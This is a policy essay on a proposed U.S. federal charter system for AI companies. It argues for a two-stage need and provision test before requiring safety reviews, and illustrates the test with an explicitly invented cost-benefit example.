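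Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's framework would require every AI company to have a public charter, and combines ideas from bank charters with the testing required for nuclear materials. Her *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) calls the charter's conditions a "mandatory price of entry into the AI industry". The conditions it describes concern a company's conduct, what else it owns and whether its models are safe, but do not include proof that the country needs another AI company.

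The question of need could still arise. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and members could vote against one because they thought there were already enough. American regulators must also consider the "convenience and needs" of the community when deciding whether to insure a new bank's deposits. A bill that followed banking law closely might include a similar requirement for AI.

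The framework comes closer to a test of protection. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast. Jayapal writes in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that the law would ban models that could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or "facilitate crime". The last category could include almost any general model, since a chatbot that can write emails can also write fraudulent ones.

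She also argues that nobody else provides enough protection, because AI harms can spread too fast for later enforcement and fines do not truly deter companies. This may well be right about an attack on a power grid, but the framework would apply the same conclusion to the whole industry, so a small firm whose program sorts invoices might need a charter for the same reason as OpenAI. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, defends the idea by pointing out that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to meet public terms, as Common Dreams reports in *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. But a nuclear operator is much easier to define than an AI company.

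Other conditions are about market power. According to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, Jayapal said on 1 December that Amazon would have to keep either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems and sell the other. A split might give customers more choice, but a separate AI company could release a dangerous model just as easily.

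### The two-stage test

Lawmakers could build a more selective test from these precedents and from the way American agencies are supposed to justify new rules. Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guide for agencies and does not bind Congress. Under it, agencies should first identify the problem, such as a market failure, and consider whether an alternative to a new rule, such as product liability lawsuits, could solve it. They should also have especially strong evidence before controlling who may enter an industry, unless the controls are indispensable to health and safety. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in 2023, and Trump ordered it reinstated in January 2025.

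The resulting test has two stages:

- **Need test:** could this kind of system cause serious external harm that people cannot reasonably avoid?
- **Provision test:** do developers, buyers, insurers or courts already remove enough of that harm?

The government should require a review only if the answer to the need test is yes and the answer to the provision test is no. Protection is "enough" when a review would cost more than the further harm it would prevent. The answers apply to a class of systems, such as all models that score above a certain level on a cyberattack test, so a reviewer would still have to judge each model in the class.

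A coding assistant that writes faulty programs does not pass the need test, because its customers bear the loss and can switch to another assistant. A model that can find unknown flaws in hospital software passes the need test, because a hospital cannot choose which model a criminal uses or repair a flaw it doesn't know about. The model then goes to the provision test, where buyers offer the hospital almost no protection and courts offer little.

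Jayapal's leading example would not pass the need test as worded. She describes Sam, a 19-year-old who, by her account, died after ChatGPT gave him false and dangerous medical information. Sam was a user, so the harm was not external. Lawmakers could widen the need test to include serious harm that users cannot foresee. More would then depend on the provision test, since a grieving family usually knows which company to sue.

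#### Who has to prove what

The government should have to prove need, because it is proposing to restrict a business. Hospital certificate-of-need laws show the risk of making the applicant prove it. Officials could prove little without the developers' own test results, so developers would have to hand those over. A rival would be allowed to submit evidence that a class of models is dangerous, but not that the market already has enough of them.

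Once officials have shown a serious danger, developers should have to prove that existing protection is enough, since they know their safeguards, contracts and insurance far better than officials do. If the evidence at either stage is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof would lose, which is the government on need and the developers on provision. This is less demanding for developers than drug approval, where the company bears the whole burden of proof.

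#### What evidence counts

The best evidence for the need test would come from capability evaluations and real incidents. Officials should count only the harm that attackers could not do with models they already have. Before it suspended Fable 5, the government seems not to have checked whether attackers could do the same harm with those models.

For the provision test, officials could look at safeguard evaluations, the limits in insurance policies, court judgments and what developers did when safety cost them money. A voluntary pledge should count for little, since a company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Money paid after a disaster should not count as harm removed. An insurer may buy a hospital new computers, but that does not undo the delay for patients whose ambulances were diverted. A lawsuit counts only to the extent that fear of it made the developer more careful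 beforehand.

If a developer claims that its customers insist on safety, officials could check Frazier's two conditions, that buyers know how risky each model is and that they have a range of models to choose from. He thinks buyers' knowledge is improving but that their choice is far from adequate in the consumer market, where he puts OpenAI's share at about 60 percent. Even if both conditions were met, buyers would reward developers mostly for protecting the buyers themselves.

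#### When the answer expires

The answers should expire after about a year, because both the danger and the protection change quickly. For example, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated attack on industrial controls about a month after the first version had failed. From 1935, Norway approved drugs for five years at a time, and Jayapal's charters would last ten years. A serious attack, a much more capable model or a new kind of insurance should reopen the question before the year is up.

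Officials might also miss the deadline. If the review then lapsed at once, the public could be left unprotected just because officials were busy, but if it continued, nobody would have to justify it again. One compromise would be to extend the previous decision once, for perhaps 90 days.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a class of models would cause an expected $500 million of external harm a year if nobody did anything about it. Developers, buyers, insurers and courts together prevent a share *m* of that harm. A review would prevent half of what is left, and it would cost $130 million in testing and delay. Its net gain, in millions of dollars, is

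0.5 × (1 − *m*) × 500 − 130.

| Share the market removes (*m*) | Harm left | Harm the review prevents | Net gain from the review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | $400 million | $200 million | $70 million |
| 0.4 | $300 million | $150 million | $20 million |
| 0.48 | $260 million | $130 million | 0 |
| 0.6 | $200 million | $100 million | −$30 million |
| 0.8 | $100 million | $50 million | −$80 million |

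The review is worth having if the market removes less than 48 percent of the harm. If the market removes 60 percent, $200 million of harm remains, and the review would cost more than the $100 million of harm it would prevent. If testing and delay cost only $80 million, the break-even share would rise to 68 percent, and the review would be worth having even if the market removed 60 percent.

#### If nobody knows *m*

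Nobody can measure *m* precisely. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If officials have to decide once and cannot learn more, they can use the average, 0.5. The review would then prevent $125 million of harm, $5 million less than it costs, so they should not require it.

But they would do much better if they knew *m*. They would require the review if *m* were 0.2, for a gain of $70 million, and skip it if *m* were 0.8. Knowing *m* is worth $35 million on average, so they should be willing to spend up to that much to learn it. Incident reports and voluntary testing could provide some of the information.

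A review can also be worth having when it will probably lose money. If there is a 60 percent chance that *m* is 0.6 and a 40 percent chance that it is 0.1, the review loses $30 million in the first case and gains $95 million in the second, for an average gain of $20 million. Conover and Bailey estimated the opposite pattern for the hospital laws, with benefits that probably exceeded the costs but a loss on average.

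The market may also prevent a much larger share of some harms than of others. Suppose $200 million of the expected harm comes from frequent, small frauds, of which the market prevents 90 percent, and $300 million comes from rare disasters, of which it prevents 10 percent. The market then prevents $210 million of the $500 million, or 42 percent, so the review is worth having, with a net gain of $15 million. Someone who averaged the two percentages would get 50 percent and wrongly reject the review.

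A narrower review could do better still. If it covered only disasters and cost $90 million, it would prevent half of the remaining $270 million in harm, for a net gain of $45 million. Officials should therefore run the provision test separately for each kind of harm where they can, and let developers skip tests for dangers the market already handles.

#### If the harm cannot be undone

The calculation so far treats a 0.5 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster as no worse than a certain loss of $500 million. Many people would disagree, for the same reason that they pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss from fire. A country can absorb a loss of $500 million, but after a $100 billion disaster it may be unable to rebuild some of what it lost, and it cannot bring back the dead.

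Officials can allow for this by counting each dollar of disaster loss as more than a dollar. If they counted it as $1.50 and all the harm were disaster loss, a review at *m* = 0.6 would gain $20 million instead of losing $30 million. The break-even share would rise from 48 to about 65 percent. Officials should publish the weight they use, because a large enough weight could justify almost any review.

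Waiting for better evidence also costs more when nobody can reverse a release. Suppose again that *m* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and that officials will learn which after a year. If the developer offers its model through an app and updates it every year, each year's review costs $130 million. Officials who start without a review and add one in the second year if *m* is 0.2 can expect to gain $35 million. If they start with a review and drop it in the second year if *m* is 0.8, they can expect to gain $30 million, so waiting is slightly better.

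If the developer publishes the model's weights, a review in the second year comes too late. A review before publication costs $130 million once and prevents an expected $125 million of harm in each of the two years, for a net gain of $120 million. This assumes that attackers have no equally capable model during those two years. If a foreign developer publishes one after six months, the American review prevents only about $63 million of harm, less than half its cost, unless hospitals and others use those months to repair their systems.
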